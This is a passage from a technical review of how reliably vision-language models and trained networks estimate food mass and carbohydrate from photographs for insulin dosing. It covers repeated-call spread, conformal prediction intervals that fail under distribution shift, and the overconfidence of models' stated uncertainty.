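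The measurements of repeat spread are more reliable than the measurements of accuracy because they need no reference values, and 500 answers are more than enough to estimate the spread precisely for any one photograph. They don't show how typical these 13 photographs are.

Street also had a position on the question before he ran the study. In January 2026, *DTN UK statement on large language models* (Street, 2026) advised clinicians, on behalf of the Diabetes Technology Network UK, to warn patients against relying on AI for insulin adjustments. He presents the 26,904 queries as the quantitative evidence for that statement. This doesn't change the counts, but it probably partly explains how prominently the worst cases feature.

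Several readers complained that the study has no human comparison. They argued that without one, nobody can say the models are less safe than the guesswork they would replace. The reply on the blog was that many studies have already shown that people count carbohydrate inaccurately, but that their estimates are generally less spread out than the models'. Another point in the reply was that users blindly trust a model's number when they might question another guess.

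That may well be true, but the study can't show it because it contains no human estimates. A smaller spread also isn't enough to make people safer. Claude's estimates for the sandwich had almost no spread and were still 12 g off, and a person who consistently underestimated bread would be no better. Comparing the total error of people and models on the same weighed plates would settle the question. Diabettech's *Almost AGI?*, a later post about newer models, argues that there is still no evidence that they beat people at carbohydrate counting.

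### Variation between photographs

Street sent exactly the same file each time, but a user who photographs a meal twice gets two slightly different pictures. Wang and colleagues measured both how much estimates vary when the same photograph is sent repeatedly and how much they vary between two photographs of the same meal. They collected 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one meal. The camera angle differed in ten pairs, and the arrangement of the dishes differed in the other ten. They sent each photograph 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with a fixed prompt and settings chosen to minimise randomness.

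Their analysis treats each answer as an average plus noise, Y = μ + ε, where μ is the average answer to that photograph and ε varies from call to call around zero. For photographs A and B of the same meal, the difference between two answers is

D = YA − YB = (μA − μB) + (εA − εB).

Squaring this and taking the average removes the cross terms, because the noise averages zero and the calls are independent. What remains is

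E[D²] = (μA − μB)² + Var(YA) + Var(YB).

The term (μA − μB)² measures the variation between photographs, and the two variances measure the variation within each. Suppose the average answers are 60 g for photograph A and 50 g for photograph B, with standard deviations of 4 g and 3 g. Then E[D²] = 100 + 16 + 9 = 125, and the typical difference between two answers is √125 ≈ 11.2 g.

Averaging repeated calls shrinks only the two variances. With five calls per photograph, their sum falls from 25 to 5, and the typical difference becomes √105, or 10.2 g. More calls can't bring it below 10 g. Since both photographs show the same food, at least one of the two averages must be 5 g or more from the truth. A second photograph is therefore a useful check even for someone without a kitchen scale.

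GPT-5.1's answers varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o. The two models' answers varied about equally when the same photograph was sent repeatedly, but GPT-5.1's average answers changed more when the picture changed. Rearranging the dishes affected GPT-4o's answers more than changing the camera angle did, while both changes affected GPT-5.1's about equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer model is more sensitive to small visual details, which can help it detect real differences in the food but also makes its answers less consistent when the food hasn't changed. Two of the three researchers own shares in a start-up that wants to sell this technology.

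They did not compare any answer with the true nutrient content, so their formula has no term for an error that all the photographs share. Adding one is simple. The error of a single answer has three parts:

- the difference between the truth and the model's average over all photographs of the meal, which is the shared bias;
- the difference between that average and the average for this photograph;
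- the difference between the average for this photograph and this particular answer.

Their squares add up in the same way. In the example, the 10 g gap between the photographs suggests a variance of about 10² ÷ 2 = 50 between photographs, and the variance within a photograph averages 12.5. Suppose the meal really contains 75 g and the model's average over all photographs is 55 g. The typical error of one answer is then √(400 + 50 + 12.5), or 21.5 g. Unlimited calls on one photograph would reduce it to 21.2 g, and unlimited photographs with unlimited calls would reduce it to 20 g.

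The proportions in that example are invented, but Li's repeated calls to newer models point to the same conclusion. If those models' errors roughly follow bell curves, removing all the variation between calls would reduce the typical error by about a tenth at most.

### What repeated calls can reveal

A wide spread among repeated estimates is a warning, even without a reference value. If five answers to one photograph run from 40 to 90 g, at least one must be off by 25 g or more. The spread also tends to be wide when the photograph contains little information. Wang and colleagues found that estimates of salt and fibre fluctuated more than those of energy, carbohydrate or protein. They attribute this to the lack of visual cues, which leaves the model to guess from a broad range of possibilities.

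A narrow spread is much harder to interpret. The thickness of the bread was apparently just as hard for Claude to judge as salt is for GPT-5.1, but Claude made the same assumption every time. The spread reflects how consistent a model's answers are, and consistent answers can be wrong. Street describes the spread as the only reliable signal of uncertainty and advises people to query three to five times. That advice would have worked for the paella but not for the sandwich. He more or less acknowledges this when he warns that getting the same wrong answer 500 times is no reason to trust it more.

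Repeating the query protects well against rare outliers if the system takes the median answer. If 1% of a model's answers to a photograph are wildly wrong, the median of five answers is wildly wrong only if at least three of them are, which happens about once in 100,000 times.

Taking the median of repeated calls works less well when the errors concentrate on particular meals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by more than 5 units in 12% of its answers on the five meals. If the rate were 12% on every photograph, the median of five calls would cut it to about 1.4%. But the rate could also be 60% on one photograph and zero on the other four. Then the median for that photograph would be off by that much 68% of the time, more often than a single call.

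Averaging two calls usually gives a better estimate if each call uses a different photograph of the meal. With the variances in the example, and ignoring the shared bias, one answer is typically 7.9 g from the model's long-run average for the meal. Averaging two calls on the same photograph reduces that to 7.5 g, while averaging one call on each of two photographs reduces it to 5.6 g. Wang and colleagues recommend both methods but note that they take time, money and patience. Neither method reduces the shared bias. Correcting that requires outside information, such as the width of the plate or the carbohydrate figure on the bread packet.

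## Prediction intervals that fail with a new camera or a new food

A model's past errors on weighed meals are outside information too, and they show how wide an interval around its next estimate should be. Conformal prediction sets that width, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the intervals will contain the true value. It needs only the model's answers, so it works for a commercial VLM as well as for a small specialised network. But the guarantee assumes that new photographs resemble the old ones, and a new camera or a new food is enough to break that assumption.

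### From past errors to an interval

The usual version is split conformal prediction. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, compare it with the full version, which takes much more computing. For 90% intervals, the split version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled meals that played no part in training the model.
2. Have the model estimate each one, and note the size of each error.
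3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to each new estimate, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

With 19 weighed meals, a 90% interval uses the 18th smallest error, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that error is 22 g of carbohydrate, the interval for an estimate of 45 g is 23 to 67 g.

This works because, if the new meal is the same sort of meal as the 19 old ones, its unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 errors. The interval contains the true value whenever that rank is 18 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. This holds however accurate the model is, though a bad model gets wide intervals. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that with n old meals, coverage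 is at least 90% and, if no errors are tied, at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1).

That figure is an average over all possible calibration sets, and coverage from a small set can be much lower. With 19 meals, there is about a one in twelve chance that the intervals will cover less than 80% of future meals. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 labelled examples, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

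A fixed margin of 22 g is too wide for an apple and probably too narrow for a lasagne. The margin can vary with the meal if errors are measured as ratios, or as grams divided by a difficulty score for the photograph. If that score is poor, average coverage still holds, but the intervals are too wide for some meals and too narrow for others.

The rank argument assumes that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. If a new camera makes the errors larger, the new error will have rank 19 or 20 more than 10% of the time, and coverage will fall below 90%.

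### The same intervals on other photographs

Lian measured how far coverage can fall. He trained a network on Nutrition5k, a public collection of cafeteria dishes, and set its intervals from its errors on dishes held out of training. For 90% of those dishes, the estimate was within a factor of 1.35 of the true weight, so each interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.35 to the estimate multiplied by 1.35. An estimate of 100 g gets the interval 74 to 135 g.

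Lian then applied these intervals to three other collections. ASA24 has the National Cancer Institute's studio photographs of single foods, ECUSTFD shows whole foods beside a coin, and the Food Portion Benchmark (FPB) shows Central Asian meals, mostly on trays, from several angles. He also trained a larger network on Nutrition5k and ASA24 together, excluding the ASA24 test foods, and set its intervals from errors on both, which raised k to 2.07.

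| Test photographs | Coverage, k = 1.35 | Median width | Coverage, k = 2.07 | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k | 89.8% | 101 g | n/a | n/a |
| ASA24 | 32.1% | 58 g | 88.7% | 156 g |
| ECUSTFD | 49.3% | 71 g | 91.3% | 199 g |
| FPB | 0.9% | 28 g | 7.0% | 69 g |

The cafeteria network's intervals were narrowest on the FPB trays, where its estimates were most wrong, so anyone who took a narrow interval as a sign of reliability would have trusted those estimates most. The width is proportional to the estimate, so a width of 28 g corresponds to an estimate of about 46 g, but half of the FPB photographs showed more than 456 g of food.

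The larger factor restored coverage on ASA24 and ECUSTFD, but it made the intervals wide. For an estimate of 100 g of cooked rice, the interval now runs from 48 to 207 g, which contains about 14 to 58 g of carbohydrate. At one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, the dose would be between 1.4 and 5.8 units. The good result on ECUSTFD was also partly luck, since neither training nor calibration included any of its photographs. FPB was just as new to the network, and the wider intervals still missed 93% of the time there.

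Lian's intervals resemble conformal ones but have no formal guarantee, for two reasons. He trained five copies of the network and averaged their estimates, but most of the calibration errors came from single copies. Photographs of the same food also tend to share an error, so they aren't independent evidence. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends conformal prediction to such groups by giving each group the same total weight, however many cases it contains. But neither problem explains the collapse in coverage. When Lian recalibrated the cafeteria network with the averaged estimates on separate Nutrition5k dishes, coverage elsewhere hardly changed, at 33.1%, 50.7% and 0.9%.

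Prediction intervals also fail in image tasks unrelated to food. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested ten ways of attaching 90% intervals to numbers estimated from images, including conformal prediction. All ten worked when the test images resembled the training images. The paper also tested them on six collections of real images, most with a deliberate difference between training and test images, such as a different country or hospital. On these collections, none of the five methods that gave an interval for every image reached 90% coverage. When networks trained on images of contracted hearts had to estimate the volume of a chamber in filled hearts, coverage was 60% to 80%.

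### Framing and density

One cause of the collapse in Lian's study is how much of the scene a photograph shows. On ECUSTFD, when the photograph showed a scene twice as wide, the cafeteria network's estimate for the same object fell by about 20%. The FPB trays were farther from the camera and often at an angle, and the network typically estimated 14% of their true mass.

On ECUSTFD photographs taken from above, the typical ratio of estimated to true mass was 1.02, but only by coincidence. Those scenes are about half as wide as Nutrition5k's, and the close framing had apparently been offsetting an underestimate. When Lian used the coin to shrink the photographs to the scale of the training images, the estimates fell to 0.47 times the true mass. A coin in the picture therefore makes the error more consistent but doesn't remove it. Labelled photographs from the same setting can then correct it.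 The analysis was unplanned, and shrinking the photographs added blank borders that the network had never seen in training.

Food density is the other cause. As with rice and crackers, the cafeteria network underestimated some foods and overestimated others. On ASA24, its ratio of estimated to true mass was 0.21 for a small container of fruit yogurt, 0.37 for cream of tomato soup, 2.67 for pita bread and 6.87 for Apple Cinnamon Cheerios. An interval with k = 1.35 contains the true mass only if this ratio is between 0.74 and 1.35. More than half of the foods had typical ratios outside that range, which accounts for most of the drop to 32.1%. For an estimate of 100 g, an interval wide enough for the Cheerios would run from about 15 to 690 g.

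A larger network trained on the same cafeteria dishes was no more accurate on ASA24 photographs that neither network had been trained on. Its MAE was 56.7 g, against 56.3 g for the smaller one.

### The confidence that Qwen3-VL stated

Qwen3-VL-32B, the VLM in Lian's comparison, was less accurate than the network on cafeteria dishes but more consistent elsewhere. Its typical ratio of estimated to true mass was between 0.69 and 1.10 across the four collections. (Alibaba has since released newer Qwen models.) Lian's prompt also asked for the probability that the estimated total was within 50 g of the true mass. That probability can be checked directly, unlike the confidence scores in the iAPS prompt.

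| Test photographs | Average stated probability | Share within 50 g |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition5k | 74.5% | 60.8% |
| ASA24 | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| ECUSTFD | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| FPB | 73.6% | 19.4% |

Qwen was overconfident on all four, by 14 to 21 percentage points on three of them and by 54 on FPB. A margin of 50 g is large for an apple but only 11% of a typical FPB tray, so a calibrated model would have given a much lower probability for FPB. Qwen gave about the same probability as it did for cafeteria plates. It was prompted to judge its confidence from visible boundaries, scale cues and hidden ingredients, and its highest probabilities were for single foods beside a coin. Its confidence seems to have reflected how clear the picture was, but not the amount of food.

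Subtracting a fixed number of points from these confidence figures wouldn't make them useful, because they were barely related to how good the answers were. Lian measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Qwen's values were between 0.43 and 0.57.

### Photographs from the setting of use

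Labelled photographs from the place where people will use the system are the most dependable remedy. Training on other foods from ASA24 cut Lian's error on the ASA24 test foods from 67.9 to 42.0 g. Training on FPB photographs cut its error on unseen FPB trays from 467.5 to 161.7 g. Qwen's error on those trays was 248.5 g.

Recalibrating on labelled photographs also repairs the intervals. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained tumour classifiers on tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others. Conformal prediction lost its stated coverage at the new clinics, and recalibrating on 1,000 images from those clinics restored it. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that repeating this for every site could be a very large burden. A phone app would need recalibrating for each kitchen where it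 is used.

The photographs used to set the intervals also have to match how people will use the system, and even photographs from the same dataset may not. When Lian set intervals from FPB's own training photographs, the intervals contained the true value for only 78.1% of the FPB test photographs. This is probably because the training photographs mostly show single items, with a median of 204 g, while the test photographs mostly show whole trays. Gustafsson and colleagues created a mismatch on purpose by training networks to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells and testing them on images with 1 to 200. Even when they averaged a group of networks, which is often considered the best method, coverage fell to about 59%.

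An easier repair needs only unlabelled photographs from the new setting. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a weighted form of conformal prediction that gives calibration examples more weight if similar inputs are common in the new setting. It suits a canteen that starts to serve more soup, if the calibration set includes soup. It can't fix a change of camera distance, which can make a side plate and a dinner plate look identical, because it assumes that the relation between image and true value stays the same.

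Weighing a few local meals at least shows whether the intervals still work. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) recommends this kind of check for models that predict kidney disease, after coverage fell from 0.97 to 0.22 on a new group of patients. Twenty meals are enough to expose a failure of that size, but not to reliably distinguish 90% coverage from 80%. Working 90% intervals have a 99.8% chance of containing the true value for at least 14 of the 20 meals, whereas intervals with 32% coverage would almost never reach 14.

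### Recognising unfamiliar photographs

A system can also compare each new photograph with its training photographs and flag it if none are similar. Lian did this with image features from a standard DINOv2 network. His threshold flagged only 1.4% of the cafeteria test dishes, but 97.0% of the photographs from FPB, 95.5% of those from ASA24 and 74.2% of those from ECUSTFD. Among the ASA24 photographs, however, similarity barely helped identify which estimates were badly wrong (a rank correlation of −0.08).

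Refusing to answer on unfamiliar images may therefore help less than it seems. In the heart test by Gustafsson and colleagues, rejecting 29% of the images raised coverage only from about 73% to 75%, although the same method had worked almost perfectly on computer-generated images. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, for COVID-19 data in tables, coverage after a change of setting ranged from 12% to 100%. The standard detectors flagged every change, whether it was harmless or catastrophic.

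Some conformal methods make some of their failures visible. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes a system that lists the possible positions of a spacecraft in an image. Its 90% sets, calibrated on synthetic images, contained the true position for 80.4% and 66.0% of the images in two real collections. But in roughly half of the misses the set was empty, which an operator would notice. An interval built around a point estimate is never empty, so when a food model's interval misses the true value, it looks like any other interval.

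### One weighed photograph per food

Much of Lian's remaining error on ASA24 was specific to each food, so a system can correct for it when the food is known. He compared the estimate for one labelled photograph of each test food with its label, then corrected the estimates for the food's other photographs by three quarters of the difference, on a logarithmic scale. He used only three quarters because a single photograph is weak evidence.

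For brown rice, the network trained on both collections estimated 123 g where the label gave 167 g. The full correction would be 167 ÷ 123 = 1.36, and the partial one is 1.36 to the power of 0.75, or 1.26. Multiplying the other five rice estimates by 1.26 cut their average error from 48.7 to 20.7 g. Over all 162 foods, one labelled photograph reduced the MAE from 42.6 to 28.3 g, and three reduced it to 26.7 g. Scaling the labelled weight by the visible area of food, without the network, gave a larger error of 48.0 g.

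These results are probably close to the best case, because the labelled photograph and the others showed the same plate under the same light, usually with the same framing. A reference photograph from someone's kitchen would bring the framing error back. The method suits a cafeteria menu or a person who eats the same breakfast every day, but it doesn't help with a restaurant dish the person has never weighed.

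The interval has to change along with the estimate. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for predictions about a new group with only a few labelled cases. The method uses half of those cases, rounded down, to adjust the estimate. It sets the interval's width using the remaining cases and the errors left in other groups after the same adjustment. The estimate for a new food therefore wouldn't shift until the food had two labelled photographs. The paper tests the method on simulations and US income data, not on photographs. The guarantee also assumes that the new food is, in effect, a random draw from the same population of foods as the old ones.

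### A portion estimator added to a VLM

Another approach is to reduce the error itself by giving a VLM a better sense of volume. Liao and Li (2026), in *Geometry-Enhanced Portion Estimation for Multimodal LLMs*, leave the recognition to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which names each food, draws a box around it and gives a plausible range for its density. A small trained network then divides the image into 24 × 24 patches and estimates three things: the share of each patch that belongs to each food, the height of the food in each patch, and each food's density, which it keeps close to Gemini's range. The mass of a food is

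mass = density × sum over patches of (share × height).

The shares of all foods and the background add up to one in every patch, so the same area isn't counted twice when two foods overlap. The network learns whatever height values make the masses match the kitchen scale, so they aren't measurements in centimetres.

This cut the average error per food from 28.1 to 16.7 g on Nutrition5k, from 66.9 to 43.6 g on FPB, and from 41.0 to 27.4 g on freehand phone photographs of weighed meals. On 100 dishes with several foods, the error was 16.5 g. The five VLMs that estimated grams directly had larger errors, from 24.1 g for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 36.2 g for Claude Opus 4.8, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in between. Newer models have since replaced all five.

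Gemini's density ranges address one of the two causes in Lian's study, but the method doesn't determine the scale of a photograph. Liao and Li trained a separate network for each collection and haven't shown that a network trained on one collection works on photographs from another. Since the heights match the grams of one collection, the framing problem could well return with a new camera. The method also underestimates heavy portions and misses oil and sugar. Its error figures include only foods that Gemini recognised, which made up 64% of the mass on FPB. Better accuracy in one setting would justify narrower intervals there, but they would need the same checks before use anywhere else.

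### Coverage for one food or one person

Even with a perfectly matched calibration set, the 90% coverage is an average over many meals. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that people often misread it as applying to the particular interval they are looking at. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. Intuitively, no two plates are identical, so nobody has a record of past errors on exactly this plate.

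The rarer a food is, the further its coverage can fall below the overall rate. If the intervals miss on 10% of all meals and every miss is a rice meal, coverage for rice is 80% when rice makes up half of all meals and zero when it makes up a tenth.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* Average coverage was on target, but in 57 of 68 checks the usual methods' coverage was below target for a group singled out as high-risk. Large errors were more common in some groups than in the rest of the population. More data doesn't help such a group unless it gets its own, wider interval.

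A separate interval for a group needs at least nine labelled cases to reach 90% coverage. With n cases, even a margin as large as the biggest recorded error gives a coverage of only n/(n + 1), which is 80% for four cases. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant had 86.7% coverage with the common interval and only 55.6% with their own, because there were so few of them. Pooling more of the data and never letting the group's interval be narrower than the common one raised coverage to 91.1%, but made the intervals much wider. A food app would face the same choice between low coverage and wide intervals for every dish with few labelled examples.

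Coverage also depends on a person's diet. In the earlier example, the intervals cover 99% of salads and 60% of rice dishes. If 77% of the calibration meals are salads and the rest are rice dishes, average coverage is 90%, but it falls to about 80% for someone who eats equal numbers of each, even though the camera and the foods are the same. Mehrtens and colleagues saw coverage fail in this way when they changed only the proportions of healthy and diseased tissue.

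Misses can also cluster in particular people, as Li's finding that errors are correlated within a person suggests. Someone who always eats from a deep bowl may get an interval that is too low at every meal.

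## Asking a model how sure it is

Setting intervals from past errors requires weighed meals from the place where the model will be used, whereas adding one line to the prompt is enough to ask the model for its own uncertainty with every estimate. How useful the answer is depends partly on what the prompt asks for.

### Three requests

A prompt can ask a model for the probability that its answer is right. That works for "Is this rice or couscous?", but an estimate of 45 g is almost never exactly right, so the probability has no clear meaning for a quantity. The confidence scores in the iAPS prompt had this problem.

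A prompt can instead ask for the probability that the estimate is within a tolerance, as Lian's did with a tolerance of 50 g for food. The wording needs care. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models, in text, to guess the age at which someone will die and to say how certain they are of being within five years. But its general instructions define confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, so it is unclear whether the model should report that probability or the probability of being within five years.

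The third request is for a prediction interval. The user specifies the probability and the model gives the width, the reverse of a request with a fixed tolerance. An interval can also extend further on one side of the estimate than the other, which is useful when an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate.

If errors follow a bell curve, a interval can be converted into the chance of being within a given distance of the estimate, and vice versa. For example, a 90% interval of 25 to 65 g around an estimate of 45 g implies a 59% chance of being within 10 g. If a model outputs this interval but also gives a 90% chance of being within 10 g, its answers are inconsistent, and a system can detect this without weighing anything.

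### Stated intervals are too narrow

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (October 2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested the third request with FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude puzzles such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models answered each puzzle with a power of ten (13 for the pennies, meaning 10^13) and an interval around it. On average, their 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. The models were small ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, that newer models have since replaced.

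Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level hardly made its intervals more likely to contain the true value. They contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% confidence, 59% when asked for 95%, and 64% when asked for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues propose that models neglect the tails, meaning the unlikely but possible answers at either end. In their account, what a model knows would support a full distribution of possible answers. In each query, however, the model works with only a slice of it, at a random position, and treats the slice as the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability and the full distribution is right, then

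coverage = β × requested level.

With β = 0.65, a request for a 90% interval gives 59% coverage and a request for a 99% interval gives 64%, close to GPT-4o-mini's results. Under this account, the slice moves from query to query, so a possible remedy is to ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

The slice is an assumption that fits the data, but nobody has observed one inside a model. Combining intervals also works only if the full distribution is accurate and the intervals vary. If Claude's intervals for the cheese sandwich were as stable as its estimates, combining hundreds of them wouldn't reach the true value.

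Larger models are also overconfident. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues put 400 questions about population statistics to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since replaced. One question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Larger models did better, with 42.6% coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning widened the intervals but didn't reliably improve their coverage.

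The prompt's wording may explain part of this poor result. The example prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval" around a percentage. In survey reports, that phrase usually refers to sampling error alone, which is small in a large survey. Some models may have given the margin a survey would report, which is much narrower than their own uncertainty about the answer.

In a third test, models did better, but their intervals were still too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical forecasts, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, after letting them search older news articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Naming the 90% level in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75%. Without the search tool, more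 reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, so the finding by Hobor and colleagues doesn't hold everywhere.

All three studies used only text questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) is the closest recent test with images, and it puts 80% intervals around the year of an artwork. But those intervals come from a statistical model fitted to labelled examples, so they don't show what range a VLM would give if asked. It would be easy to ask VLMs for 90% ranges on photographs of weighed meals and count how often the ranges contain the true value, but no one seems to have published such a test. There is no obvious reason to expect wider ranges from photographs, and scale ambiguity adds an error that the text questions don't have.

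### The interval score

Since very wide intervals always win on coverage, Epstein and colleagues and Qin and Andriushchenko also use the interval score, which statisticians have used since the 1970s:

score = width + (2/α) × distance missed.

Here α is the allowed share of misses, so for a 90% interval it is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. The distance missed is zero if the true value is inside the interval. Lower scores are better.

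Suppose a meal contains 75 g of carbohydrate. An interval of 40 to 60 g is 20 g wide and misses by 15 g. With a penalty of 20 per gram missed, it scores 20 + 20 × 15 = 320. An interval of 30 to 80 g contains the true value, so its score is its width, 50. A useless interval of 0 to 500 g scores 500, which is worse than the narrow interval that missed.

With this multiplier, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving an honest interval that leaves a 5% chance of the true value lying beyond each end. Raising the upper end by 1 g always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes 20 points whenever the true value lies above the interval. Raising it therefore improves the average score as long as the chance of a value above the interval is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to lowering the lower end.

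Qin and Andriushchenko calculate the score on logarithms because their answers range from fractions to millions, and the largest would otherwise dominate the score. For insulin dosing, scoring carbohydrate estimates directly in grams fits better, since a gram of carbohydrate needs the same amount of insulin in a snack as in a large dinner.

### Stated and internal confidence

A model also has a confidence that it doesn't write down. Before it writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of the token it writes is a measure of this confidence. Programs can read these probabilities from open models, but many commercial services reveal few or none of them.

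*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on food photographs. Two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, had to pick the right dish from four names for 100 photographs, both in the original and in 18 degraded versions with, for example, blur, glare or low light. Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across all versions. SmolVLM usually failed to state its confidence.

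The table shows how well each signal separated Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The number of wrong answers was calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Photographs | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Slightly dark | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Dark | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
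| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Internal confidence looks much better in most rows, but the first two rows include only one wrong answer each. The rows for glare, blur and moderate darkness are stronger evidence, with 7 to 13 errors each. In very dark photographs, where Qwen was wrong most often, internal confidence did no better than stated confidence. Average internal confidence fell by only 0.06 while accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. Ferdous recommends checking a photograph's brightness before the model sees it, which a phone can do easily.

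Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in a larger comparison, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, which tested twelve open Qwen and InternVL models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of image questions. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60. The average rose to 0.71 when they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the internal probability of "true". This method worked better in larger models. The best single method, which compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, reached 0.74 but took eleven times as much computation as producing one answer.

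If a system is allowed to be wrong on at most 20% of the questions it answers, filtering by stated confidence would let it answer 28% of the questions in these tests, and filtering by the true-or-false method would let it answer 45%. The models were right 61% of the time, so a perfect filter would have let it answer about 76%. Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment.

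They also found that a low temperature makes uncertainty harder to detect. On short answers, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens had an AUROC of 0.62 at temperature 0.1 and 0.75 at temperature 1. Developers often set the temperature near zero to keep estimates stable, as Street and Lian did, and would need a second run at a higher temperature to recover this signal.

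Neither internal nor stated confidence is tied firmly to a model's answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) showed in four VLMs that deliberately manipulating an image can change internal confidence while the answer stays the same word for word. The change can be large enough to rank wrong answers above right ones. On ordinary images, the internal signals tested had median AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.83. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence is also largely independent of the reasoning a model writes before it.

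### From categories to quantities

Most of these image questions have an answer that is either right or wrong, but an estimate of a quantity may be slightly off and still be good enough. The usual measures assign the same uncertainty to a model whose probability is split evenly between 44 and 45 g as to one split evenly between 45 and 90 g, although the difference hardly affects an insulin dose in the first case and doubles it in the second. A useful signal has to take the distance between the numbers into account.

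One way to get an interval from a model is to add up the probabilities it assigns to neighbouring numbers. Epstein and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, collecting the most probable powers of ten until their total probability passed the requested level. Coverage of the 90% intervals rose from 63% to 85%, so the model's internal probabilities contained uncertainty that its stated intervals had left out. But these intervals were so wide that the interval score got worse at the 90% level, from 27.9 to 33.3, though it improved at the 95% and 99% levels.

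Measuring a model's uncertainty by the probability it assigns to its answer works less well if the model reasons before it answers. Once it has written that a sandwich has two slices of bread with 14 g of carbohydrate each, it will write "28" with near certainty, and that probability doesn't reflect its uncertainty about the 14 g.

The true-or-false method could also work for quantities if the question includes a threshold, such as "Is there more than 60 g of carbohydrate on this plate?" Asking about several thresholds would give a whole distribution. Seifi and colleagues didn't test this version.

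Counting falls between categorizing and measuring, because a count can be exactly right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three VLMs often gave a wrong count a probability above 90%. For a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA answered "four" with a probability of 92%. Repeated sampling often exposed such errors because the model switched between "three" and "four". But a few samples may not be enough. If the model answers "four" 92% of the time, five samples will all be "four" about two times in three.

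### Confident answers that barely use the image

A model can also be confident because it is answering from general knowledge instead of from the photograph. To look for such answers, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that each question was about and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Across six open VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probabilities barely changed for 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the test set.

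The output of the models' image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, did reflect the blur. Zhang trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for 83 questions on which blurring had hardly affected Qwen3-VL. The classifiers could tell blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the models' most probable answer on only 2% to 11% of those questions.

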